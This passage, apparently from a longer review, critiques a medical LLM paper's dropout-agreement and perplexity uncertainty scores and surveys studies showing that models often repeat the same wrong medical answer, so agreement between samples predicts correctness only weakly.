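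The system uses two scores to help decide how much checking an answer gets. One is the consistency of several answers generated with dropout on. The other is perplexity, which a separate model, OPT-1.3B, computes from the finished text. If either score suggests uncertainty, the system can look for more evidence, revise the answer or ask for human review.

The paper gives more than one order for these steps. In one version, the uncertainty check comes first and determines whether the system needs more evidence. In another, the PubMed search comes first for every question. The order matters when the model repeats the same wrong answer, because in the first version the system could then skip the search. Nourmohammadi and colleagues suggest a perplexity threshold of 10 but give no threshold for the dropout score, so it isn't clear how much disagreement would send an answer to a doctor.

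### An easy question

The five answers had a mean pairwise similarity of 0.95 and a spread of 0.018, which Nourmohammadi and colleagues interpret as "suggesting high confidence in the generated content". They print only about the first ten words of each answer. All five start with memory loss and then mention some kind of difficulty. In the printed text, the third and fourth are identical, and the others differ only in small words such as "the" and "can".

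Memory loss is a sensible first symptom to list. The National Institute on Aging's public booklet, *Understanding Alzheimer's Disease*, also puts memory problems first among the early signs. But such lists are common, and the fine-tuning data included collections on neurological disorders and the health of older people, so Llama had probably been trained on text very close to the answer. Its answers to such a question would likely agree closely whether or not the method can detect errors.

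A question that the system gets wrong would be a better test, and the paper mentions one. The system occasionally confused "myasthenic crisis", a dangerous weakness of the breathing muscles, with "myocardial crisis", which would concern the heart. The dropout score might have revealed the mistake if some of the five answers had described the muscles and others the heart, but not if all five had described the heart. Nourmohammadi and colleagues don't report the score for this question.

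### What the two numbers leave open

Even for the Alzheimer's question, the scores don't show that all five answers make the same claims. Suppose four answers have a similarity of 0.965 to each other, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.928 to each of them. The ten pairs then have a mean of 0.95 and a spread of 0.018, matching the reported values.

A score of 0.928 could mean a harmless rewording or a different claim, depending on the encoder, which the paper does not name. The medical encoder in the previous section gave two opposite findings an even higher score. The score also depends on the length of the answers, because a single false symptom lowers it less in a long list.

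Nourmohammadi and colleagues also treat a low standard deviation by itself as a sign of confidence, although five completely different answers can produce one too. The mean is also high in this example, so the problem doesn't change the result, but it could for other questions if the system uses only the standard deviation.

### A formula for a different comparison

The paper's text describes comparing the answers with each other, but its formula compares an answer with the question. The formula is the usual cosine similarity of two embeddings, and the paper defines A as the embedding of the user's query and B as the embedding of the generated response.

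Comparing an answer with the question mainly measures whether the answer is on topic. Two answers that each have a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the question could have any similarity to each other from 0.28 to 1. (A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so two answers on opposite sides of the question would be about 74 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.28.) Five answers could therefore disagree with each other and still have identical similarities to the question, which would give a spread of zero.

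The most likely explanation is that the formula is for the system's relevance score, and that the 0.95 does compare answers with each other. The paper gives no other formula for relevance. Llama's first answer to the Alzheimer's question had a relevance of 0.80, which the paper calls strong alignment between query and response. If relevance is the cosine in the formula, a false answer about Alzheimer's disease could score about as high as a true one.

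The abstract also gives a relevance of "around 0.80" for the full system. The only individual answer with that score is Llama's first attempt at this one question, before DeepSeek revised it.

### What made the answers differ

Nourmohammadi and colleagues report their training settings in detail, including the 715 warm-up steps for GPT-2, but they don't report the dropout rate, which layers used dropout, or the temperature. They also don't say whether they used one dropout mask for each whole answer or drew a new one at every token. With very little dropout and a temperature near zero, almost any model would write five nearly identical answers.

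Llama models normally have no active dropout, so the five answers may have differed only because of random word choice. Nourmohammadi and colleagues may have added dropout themselves, but they don't describe how.

Other researchers treat these settings as part of the method. Ma, Schell and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout on mathematics problems with five open models, two of them from the Llama family, in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026). They searched for a suitable dropout rate for each model and noted that the score also depends on the choice of layers and the number of passes. *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (2026) reports that a higher dropout rate generally made a model's answers less similar to the correct ones.

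Ma and colleagues also estimated uncertainty without comparing texts. They generated one solution with dropout off, kept it fixed, and measured how much the probabilities of the final answer's tokens varied with dropout on. These probabilities could vary even when the answer stayed the same, so five matching answers about Alzheimer's disease would not rule out such variation.

In the reported timings, Llama took 26 seconds on average to write one answer, so writing five in sequence would take about 130 seconds, but the complete pipeline took 36.5 seconds on average and 46 at most. Either the system wrote the five answers in parallel, or the timings leave out the dropout check.

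Studies in this field often omit their settings. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the temperature and random seed, how they calculated their results, who judged the answers and where to find the code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers 246 radiology studies from 2022 to 2024. Only 16.7% of them mentioned the temperature or similar settings, and 22.8% gave the number of attempts per question. Nourmohammadi and colleagues give the number of answers. They also state that they have released their code, which might supply the other missing details, but the paper gives no address for it.

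### Where the 87% comes from

The paper's main result is 87% accuracy on medical queries. In the abstract and results, this figure is for the full system, but in the description of the components and the conclusion, it is for the Llama component alone. Nourmohammadi and colleagues don't describe the test questions or say who marked the answers. They also don't say how many questions there were, so 87% could mean 13 correct answers out of 15 or 870 out of 1,000.

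Nourmohammadi and colleagues do explain how they compared the fine-tuned models' wording with reference answers. Llama had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.18 and DeepSeek R1 had 0.53. These scores measure word overlap, so they neither support nor contradict an accuracy of 87%. They also call the 87% comparable to the accuracy of Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tested on medical licensing exams. That comparison would require testing the models on the same questions, or at least equally hard ones.

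Elsewhere in the paper, they write that they lacked the computing resources to evaluate the complete system comprehensively. The 87% may therefore come from a small or informal test.

A well-documented accuracy figure still wouldn't show that the dropout score works. If the system gets 13% of questions wrong, the score is useful only if the wrong answers tend to be less consistent than the correct ones. Nourmohammadi and colleagues describe their dropout sampling as "specifically calibrated for medical applications", but they report no comparison of the score with accuracy.

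### Perplexity from a second model

The perplexity score comes from OPT-1.3B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2022. It measures how improbable the answer is under OPT, so it is not a direct measure of Llama's uncertainty. A fluent but false answer could have a lower perplexity than an accurate one full of rare drug names. The printed formula also leaves out the question. If OPT receives only the answer, a list of the signs of Parkinson's disease would get the same score whether the question was about Parkinson's or Alzheimer's.

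Nourmohammadi and colleagues report that adding evidence from PubMed reduced uncertainty, giving a perplexity of 4.13. At that perplexity, the geometric mean of the probabilities OPT gave the tokens is about 0.24, compared with 0.10 at the threshold perplexity of 10. They don't give the perplexity without the evidence, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

The reduction may also have little to do with evidence. The augmented answer printed in the paper is a list that repeats "This may include" in item after item, and language models easily predict repeated phrases. The paper describes retrieving article identifiers but not the text of the articles, so it isn't clear how much evidence the model had.

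Still, a second model's perplexity can help find errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, and computed the perplexity of the answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this predicted errors with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Results varied with the task and the pair of models. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters checked a small Llama model's answers to trivia questions that came with a supporting text, the AUROC was 0.69, worse than the 0.81 from the Llama model's own perplexity.

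The second model doesn't always have to be stronger. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found that probabilities from a weaker model could predict a stronger model's errors at least as well as the stronger model's stated confidence. So OPT's perplexity might be informative here, but Nourmohammadi and colleagues haven't tested whether it distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Small additions that would make the result informative

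Nourmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They propose further tests on MedQA and PubMedQA, ratings by clinicians and a full evaluation of the system. They explain that they lacked the computing time and the expert panel for this work. They also suggest ensembles and conformal prediction as possible improvements. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the answers a system keeps include the correct one at a chosen rate. They write that conformal prediction would require "ground-truth uncertainty labels", but the standard method needs only the correct answers, which MedQA includes.

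Much smaller additions would also help:

- The paper could state the dropout rate, the layers, the temperature and the encoder, and correct the formula if it belongs to the relevance score.
- The same question could be run again with dropout off and the temperature unchanged. If the mean similarity were still about 0.95, dropout would have added little.
- A copy of one answer with a false symptom inserted would show how far the similarity falls when the content changes. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether 0.95 is high for this encoder.
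- Each answer behind the 87% could have its dropout score and its perplexity listed beside it, along with whether it was correct. That would be enough to calculate an AUROC for each score.

The last addition would be the most useful, and it may need no new marking, since those answers must already have been marked to produce the 87% figure. At 26 seconds per answer, generating five answers to each of 100 questions would take only about 3.6 hours on the hardware in the paper. But at 87% accuracy, only about 13 of the 100 would be wrong, so the AUROC would be imprecise.

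Turning the dropout score into a probability of being correct might not take many more questions. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence score to observed accuracy that never falls as confidence rises. It often worked with as few as 50 marked examples, but these were mathematics problems, where a program can check the final number. To mark a list of early signs of Alzheimer's disease, someone would first have to decide how many missing or false signs make an answer wrong.

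## Why answers that agree can still be wrong

Suppose a model gives five matching answers about a drug dose, and a doctor concludes that the dose is probably right. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The variation between answers reflects the model's own uncertainty.
2. The similarity score registers the differences that matter clinically.
3. The model is uncertain where it is wrong.

If all three premises hold, a wrong answer comes with uncertainty, which makes the answers differ and lowers the similarity score. High agreement then indicates a right answer. The premises don't imply that disagreement indicates an error, because a model can also be uncertain about things it gets right.

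Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt the first two premises. How much the answers vary depends partly on the dropout rate or the temperature, and many similarity functions barely distinguish a statement from its negation. Better methods could reduce both problems, and a multiple-choice exam almost removes the second, since a program only has to compare letters. But a better way of comparing answers can't change whether a model is uncertain where it is wrong, because that depends on what the model has learned.

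### Why wrong answers might scatter

Most questions have few right answers and many wrong ones. A model that has learned a dose should repeat it, while one that hasn't could give a different number each time.

Suppose a model takes an exam with five options per question. It knows the answer to 70% of the questions and gives that answer 90% of the time. On the other 30% of questions, it guesses at random each time. If the model answers every question five times, all five answers will match on about 59% of the questions it knows and 0.16% of those it guesses on. When all five match, they are right 99.9% of the time.

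Now suppose the model has learned the correct answer to only 60% of the questions, still guesses on 30%, and has learned a wrong answer to the remaining 10%, which it gives 90% of the time. When five answers match, they are now right only 86% of the time. Asking twenty times instead of five would not improve this, because the model repeats the wrong answers it has learned as consistently as the correct ones.

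Xiao and colleagues tested how well agreement and correctness go together in real models. They generated thirty answers to each question and formulated three hypotheses:

- **Sim-Correct:** a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
- **Sim-Separate:** correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
- **Sim-Any:** a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers than an incorrect answer is.

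Each hypothesis has the form μ_C > μ_I, where both are average similarities. For Sim-Any, μ_C is the average of sⱼₖ over pairs in which answer j is correct and k is any other answer, and μ_I is the same average with j incorrect. Only Sim-Any is directly useful for a confidence score, because the other two require knowing which answers are correct.

All three differences were positive on all eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarisation and writing database queries, but not medicine. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the Sim-Any difference was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer's average similarity to the others also predicted whether it was correct, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82 on three datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for the average token probability.

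This is good evidence that errors tend to come with disagreement, but parts of the design favour that result. Sim-Correct, which had the largest differences, compares every answer with the correct ones, so a question that the model gets wrong all thirty times contributes nothing to the test. For questions and summaries, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and the similarity score also counted shared words. Two answers that both resemble the reference will tend to resemble each other, whether or not the model was certain. (The database queries avoid this problem, because a query counted as correct if it returned the right data.)

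The thirty answers were also sampled at six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5. An answer sampled at 1.5 is more likely to be wrong and to differ from the rest, so temperature could account for part of the link between disagreement and error. The link was weaker when the temperature was fixed at 0.25.

### Errors that survive repetition

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and fifteen more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all had the same meaning as the greedy one. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models. The number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as model size increased, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

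They then tested how well several methods separated correct answers from each kind of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's internal state added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

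The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, since these errors were selected for showing no disagreement. The fall in the other scores is more informative because it suggests that many consistent errors are hard to distinguish from correct answers even using the model's probabilities and internal state. A better way of comparing the model's answers would therefore probably not find them.

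A different model can often reveal an error that one model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that when a model agreed with itself, other models disagreed with it more if its answer was wrong.

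### Ten attempts at each medical exam question

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured consistent errors on medical questions. They asked models each of the 1,273 licensing-exam questions in the MedQA test set ten times, using temperature sampling to vary the answers. They called a question consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. They counted an inconsistent question as right if the model chose the correct option at least as often as any other.

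For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, the first four rows below are the published figures, and the last three follow from them:

| | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 66% | 47% |
| Inconsistent and right | 7% | 25% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Consistent and wrong | 23% | 13% |
| Share of consistent answers that are right | 74% | 78% |
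| Share of all answers that are right | 72% | 72% |
| Share of errors that are consistent | 82% | 46% |

At a temperature of 0.3, 74% of consistent answers were right (66 of 89), compared with 72% across all questions. Knowing that the model had answered consistently would therefore hardly have changed a doctor's estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Of the 28 wrong answers, 23 were consistent.

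At 0.7, the model was wrong just as often, but fewer than half of its errors were consistent. However, the share of questions with inconsistent but right answers also rose, from 7% to 25%.

The same mistake can count as consistent at one temperature and not at another. Suppose a model is choosing between two options, and at a temperature of 1 it gives the wrong one a probability of 70%. At 0.3 that probability becomes 94%, and at least nine of ten answers will match about 90% of the time. At 0.7 it is 77%, and at least nine will match about 29% of the time. *HACK* (2025) reports the same tendency in Mistral models, which gave more wrong answers with certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

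Raising the temperature may not expose the rest of the errors. At a temperature of 1, consistent errors still made up 13% of Bio-Medical-Llama's answers on MedQA. That figure is a little odd, though, because a higher temperature should normally reduce agreement, and the model was no less consistent overall than at 0.7.

BioMistral-7B, a weaker medical model, was less accurate when its answers agreed. At a setting of 0.3, 34% of its consistent answers were right, compared with 46% of its inconsistent ones. The model may tend to choose a particular letter whatever the question says, which would make it very consistent and usually wrong.

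These trials kept only the first three tokens of each response, enough for an answer letter but not for any reasoning. A letter is also easier to repeat than a sentence. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), Llama 3 8B wrote short answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, and ten runs produced identical text for only about 12% of its errors.

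### Where consistent errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes. A model trained repeatedly on the same false statement can give it consistently. TruthfulQA tests for this with questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, computed from five answers at a temperature of 0.7, averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but its AUROC was only 0.58.

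Outdated guidelines in the training data could also make a model's answers agree on a statement that is no longer true. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, list rapidly changing medical knowledge among the difficulties specific to medicine. Suppose a new guideline halves the dose of a drug, but the training data contain ten texts with the old dose for every one with the new. If the model's probabilities match that ratio at a temperature of 1, it gives the old dose 91% of the time, and five sampled answers all give it 62% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance that all five give the old dose rises to 95%.

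A model can also misread a question the same way on every run, since the text and the weights don't change. If it overlooks the "not" in "Which of these drugs is not safe in pregnancy?", it may name the same safe drug five times.

Questions that contain false assumptions are a related problem. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on three older models. One of their four tasks asked about things that don't exist, and the right response was to say so. Scores based on contradictions between sampled answers were useful for short factual questions but less useful on this task. The ranking of the 46 scores also changed almost completely from task to task, so a score's success on exam questions is weak evidence that it will work on questions from patients.

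Fine-tuning may make a model's answers more alike without making them more accurate. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from a model trained to follow human preferences. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when a program compared their wording, and for 79% when it compared their embeddings. In a smaller test with longer answers, compared by wording, this happened for 33.5% of the questions, and for none with the same model before this training. When the answers to each question all fall into one group, agreement can't distinguish the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

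In the MedQA trials, medical fine-tuning had opposite effects on two models. The percentages are shares of all questions, at a temperature of 0.7:

| Model | Consistent and wrong | Inconsistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 31% |
| MedLlama3, fine-tuned from it | 21% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 29% | 15% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned from it | 13% | 15% |

Fine-tuning roughly halved the first model's errors, but it removed only errors that repeating the question could have exposed. In the second model, all of the improvement came from fewer consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. The kind of error that fine-tuning reduces therefore seems to depend on how developers fine-tune the model.

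Li and colleagues tried to make errors easier to detect by fine-tuning models on several wordings of each correct answer. They hoped that a model's repeated answers would then differ in wording when it had learned the answer and in meaning when it hadn't. For Llama 3 8B on the Wikipedia passages, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.705 to 0.749. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.720, and on another dataset it did better than fine-tuning on varied wordings. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from fine-tuning itself.

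### Larger models and models that reason

Larger models give more consistent answers, which leaves less disagreement to measure. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3. It got about 19% wrong, and nearly all of those errors were consistent.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1. In all twelve comparisons, the most common answer was more likely to be right when more of the answers agreed, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model's most common answer was right 48% of the time. On questions where at least 80% of the model's fifty answers agreed, that answer was right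 only 52% of the time.

Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. The model was right 58% of the time overall and 72% when agreement was high.

Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that the most common answer in this test was correct 50% of the time with the options in their original order and 29% of the time after they were shuffled. Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict, so asking a second model doesn't catch every consistent error either.

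Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. It used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 0.6. The measure was the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a question match:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

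Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If five of six wrong answers name an embolism and the sixth names pleurisy, C is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0)/(6 × 5), or 0.67.

Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the larger model on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A doctor using a reasoning model would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but repeating the question would be less likely to expose each one. None of Althoubi's questions came from a medical test, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

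### When disagreement is harmless

Disagreement between a model's answers can be as misleading as agreement. At a temperature of 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama was inconsistent on 40% of the MedQA questions, yet its most frequent answer was right on 63% of those. Training had usually made the right option the model's most likely answer, but not likely enough to be chosen nine times out of ten.

Free text adds differences in wording, which, as *HalluScan* (2026) notes, inflate ordinary entropy. Grouping answers by meaning is supposed to remove them.

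Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help if several answers are acceptable. Suppose a doctor asks for one drug to start treating uncomplicated high blood pressure, and the model names a thiazide diuretic, an ACE inhibitor and a calcium-channel blocker equally often. The semantic entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three meanings, though the doctor might accept any of the three. A model that wrongly learned that only one was suitable would have an entropy of zero.

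### Stable answers to a reworded question

Repeating a question tests only one way of asking it. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 200 multiple-choice medical questions, half from MedQA and half from DiagnosisQA. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. After entailment models, two language models and a clinician checked that the meaning had stayed the same, 1,761 rewordings remained.

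Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered every version. Each model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability. Nothing was random, so asking a model the same version again would have produced the same answer.

Rewording a question changed the chosen option in 7% to 17% of cases on average, depending on the model. Each question had about nine rewordings, so the share of questions affected was larger. On 15% to 37% of the MedQA questions and 18% to 34% of the DiagnosisQA questions, a model was right on at least one version and wrong on at least one other. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest accuracy on the original MedQA questions, at 72%, but was also the least stable, giving both right and wrong answers across versions of 37% of them.

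Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive edits. A chatbot's answer that is stable when a doctor asks about a "myocardial infarction" may therefore change when a patient asks about a "heart attack".

Random sampling might have revealed some of this instability. If two options have similar probabilities, a small change in wording can reverse their order, and repeated sampling would produce both even without that change. Alkaeed and colleagues didn't sample answers, so their results don't show how many of the unstable questions would have looked consistent in a test like Pinhanez's.

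Asking a question in several wordings can expose some errors that repeating the same wording misses, but not all. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes a "semantic illusion", where the model is wrong on the original question but right on at least one rewording, from a "confabulation", where it confidently gives a wrong answer to every version. Semantic illusions always produce disagreement between wordings, but confabulations may not, because the model can give the same wrong answer every time.

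Models that are more consistent across prompts may even be more prone to error. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the analysis accounted for their scores on standard tests.

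## Evidence from medical questions: does agreement predict a correct answer?

A model's answers to medical questions usually agree more when they are right than when they are wrong, though how much more depends on the questions. In recent studies, the AUROC for predicting correctness from agreement has mostly been between 0.56, which is close to chance, and 0.76. None of the studies of generated text described here used dropout. Most varied the answers through random word choice, and a few by changing the prompts.

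### The same test on different questions

In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. The models answered each question ten times, and the entropy of the ten answers was the uncertainty score. They also measured how much accuracy rose when the models answered only the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

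| Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy on the more consistent half |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long patient records (LongHealth) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| Questions about biomedical research (BioASQ) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| Yes, no or maybe questions about a research abstract (PubMedQA) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| Where a patient goes after the emergency department (MIMIC-IV-ED) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

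On the patient records, self-agreement averaged 0.94 for correct answers and 0.77 for incorrect ones, but on the emergency task the averages were close, at 0.83 for correct answers and 0.79 for incorrect ones. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement reveals arbitrary errors but not reproducible ones. A model with a mistaken rule about which patients need a hospital bed would apply it on every run. The record may also lack the information needed to determine where a patient goes next, much as the blood values in Gao's study were not enough to determine who was ill.

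Repeated answers are also commonly used for self-consistency, in which a program takes the most frequent answer. With the same ten answers, this vote changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Asking the models to deliberate in various ways did no better. In 176 comparisons with a plain prompt, deliberation was significantly better in 52 and significantly worse in 54.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports similar AUROCs on multiple-choice exam questions. Its system samples eight answers from Qwen3-8B. If the eight disagree, it searches a medical library and tries again, for up to eight rounds. Disagreement in the first round predicted errors in the final answer with an AUROC of 0.68 on MedQA, 0.70 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and 0.64 on MedMCQA. These figures might differ for the first-round answers, since later rounds could change the answer. Agreement in the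 last round had an AUROC of only 0.51 on MedQA, because the system stops as soon as all eight answers match.

On 59% of the MedQA questions, all eight answers matched from the start. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. The error rate was 58.2% among questions that took four rounds to settle. But on MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the answers that were unanimous from the start were wrong. A doctor who reasonably trusted eight matching answers on MedQA would be badly misled by the same agreement score on MedXpertQA.

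### Agreement compared with stated confidence and token probability

Wang and colleagues also scored the same answers in other ways. One was to ask the model for its confidence. Another, called P(True), asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "true". The AUROCs were:

| Score | MedQA | MMLU-Pro medicine | MedQA, first eight answers all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
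| Entropy of the eight answers | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average token probability | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Agreement did best overall, but it has the same value for every question on which all eight answers match, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.50 by definition. Token probability was the best of the four measures on those questions. Across all MedQA questions, however, token probability was worse than chance, so wrong answers tended to have more predictable wording than correct ones. This may be because the system adds retrieved documents to the prompt only for difficult questions, and a model can easily predict text that it is partly copying.

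Token probability did much better in Bentegeac's study of licensing questions, but that study used only the probability of the answer letter, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over a whole text, most of which isn't the answer.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about one token, even within a single diagnosis. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but almost certain about the rest once it had written that one, so the average probability was still 0.754.

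In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) make the broadest comparison of these scores. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties. They collected ten answers to each question using nucleus sampling, which draws at random from only the most probable tokens. They shuffled the options before each answer, so a model that always picks "B" would appear inconsistent instead of certain. This removes one of the problems in the repeated MedQA trials described earlier.

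Semantic entropy, measured here as the entropy of the chosen options, performed best overall. Average token probability mostly did badly on discrimination and calibration. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models, while semantic entropy worked about as well in small models as in large ones.

For two models that write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, Testoni and Calixto also found a substitute for semantic entropy that needs less computation. They counted the tokens, self-posed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning. A simple regression on these three counts from a single answer performed nearly as well as semantic entropy. Unlike agreement, however, the regression needs marked answers for training, and they used 40% of the questions for this.

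### Diagnosis from an incomplete history

Patients reveal the facts needed for a diagnosis gradually, unlike exam questions, which supply them all at once. To test 27 confidence scores under these conditions, Ren and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 name a diagnosis after seeing a single exchange or sentence of a case, then again after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it. The cases came from DDXPlus (171 synthetic patients), MediTOD (231 doctor–patient dialogues) and MedQA (181 exam cases without the answer options).

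For GPT-4.1, the correlations between confidence and accuracy as the information increased were:

| Score | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that match the most common one | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Average similarity, general encoder | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Average similarity, medical encoder | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Graph Laplacian score | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

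The medical encoder did worse than the general one on all three sets. That fits the earlier examples in which a medical encoder gave high similarity scores to opposite findings and unrelated parts of the body.

Stated confidence correlates almost perfectly with accuracy, but this test is easier to pass than it seems. Each correlation appears to be based on only six points, one for each level of information, and the published p-values are consistent with this. Accuracy rose steadily as the models were given more of each case, so any score that also rises with the length of the case will correlate strongly with accuracy, even if it doesn't distinguish right from wrong diagnoses based on the same amount of information.

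AUROC is a more direct test, and its results were mixed. Stated confidence did better than agreement on DDXPlus and MediTOD, but it did poorly on MedQA, where the agreement scores did best.

Ren and colleagues suggest why agreement may fail to predict a correct answer early in a consultation. A patient who mentions only a fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model trained on far more text about flu may answer "flu" every time. The problem could arise even if the model's probabilities were sensible. Suppose it correctly estimates a 60% chance of flu and a 40% chance of a cold. Asked for the single most likely diagnosis, it should give flu on every run, yet 40% of such patients would have a cold. Repeating the question therefore tests whether the ranking is stable but doesn't measure how much more likely the first diagnosis is than the others.

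The paper's own method, MedConf, asks the model to check how much of the evidence is present, which counting matching answers cannot measure. The model proposes a diagnosis, and a search program retrieves passages about that disease. The model turns these into a list of expected symptoms and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has told it. It then states a confidence based on the list. For Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods, but that average includes many weak methods, so it is not a demanding comparison.

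### Short answers in women's health

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable large result in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*. They rewrote about 1,650 questions from the UK membership examination for obstetricians and gynaecologists as questions with short written answers. The questions came from a private collection, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. The model answered each one ten times at a temperature of 1 and got about half right.

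| Score | AUROC at temperature 0.2 | AUROC at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy from counts alone | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Lowering the temperature hurt the count-based version most. At a temperature of 0.2, more of the ten answers presumably fell into one group, leaving fewer differences to count. At a temperature of 1, the two versions performed almost equally well, so a hospital that receives only text from a closed model would lose little by using the count-based version.

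The marking may have made semantic entropy look better than it was. A language model both grouped the answers by meaning and checked them against the reference answer. If it treated two names for one condition as different conditions, it could split a group and also mark a correct answer wrong, which would make disagreement look like a sign of error. The scoring for semantic entropy also counted an answer as wrong if the two largest groups were the same size, so a question that produced ten different answers was automatically marked wrong. This rule can't have changed the total much, since measured accuracy was 50% with it and 51% under the scoring for perplexity.

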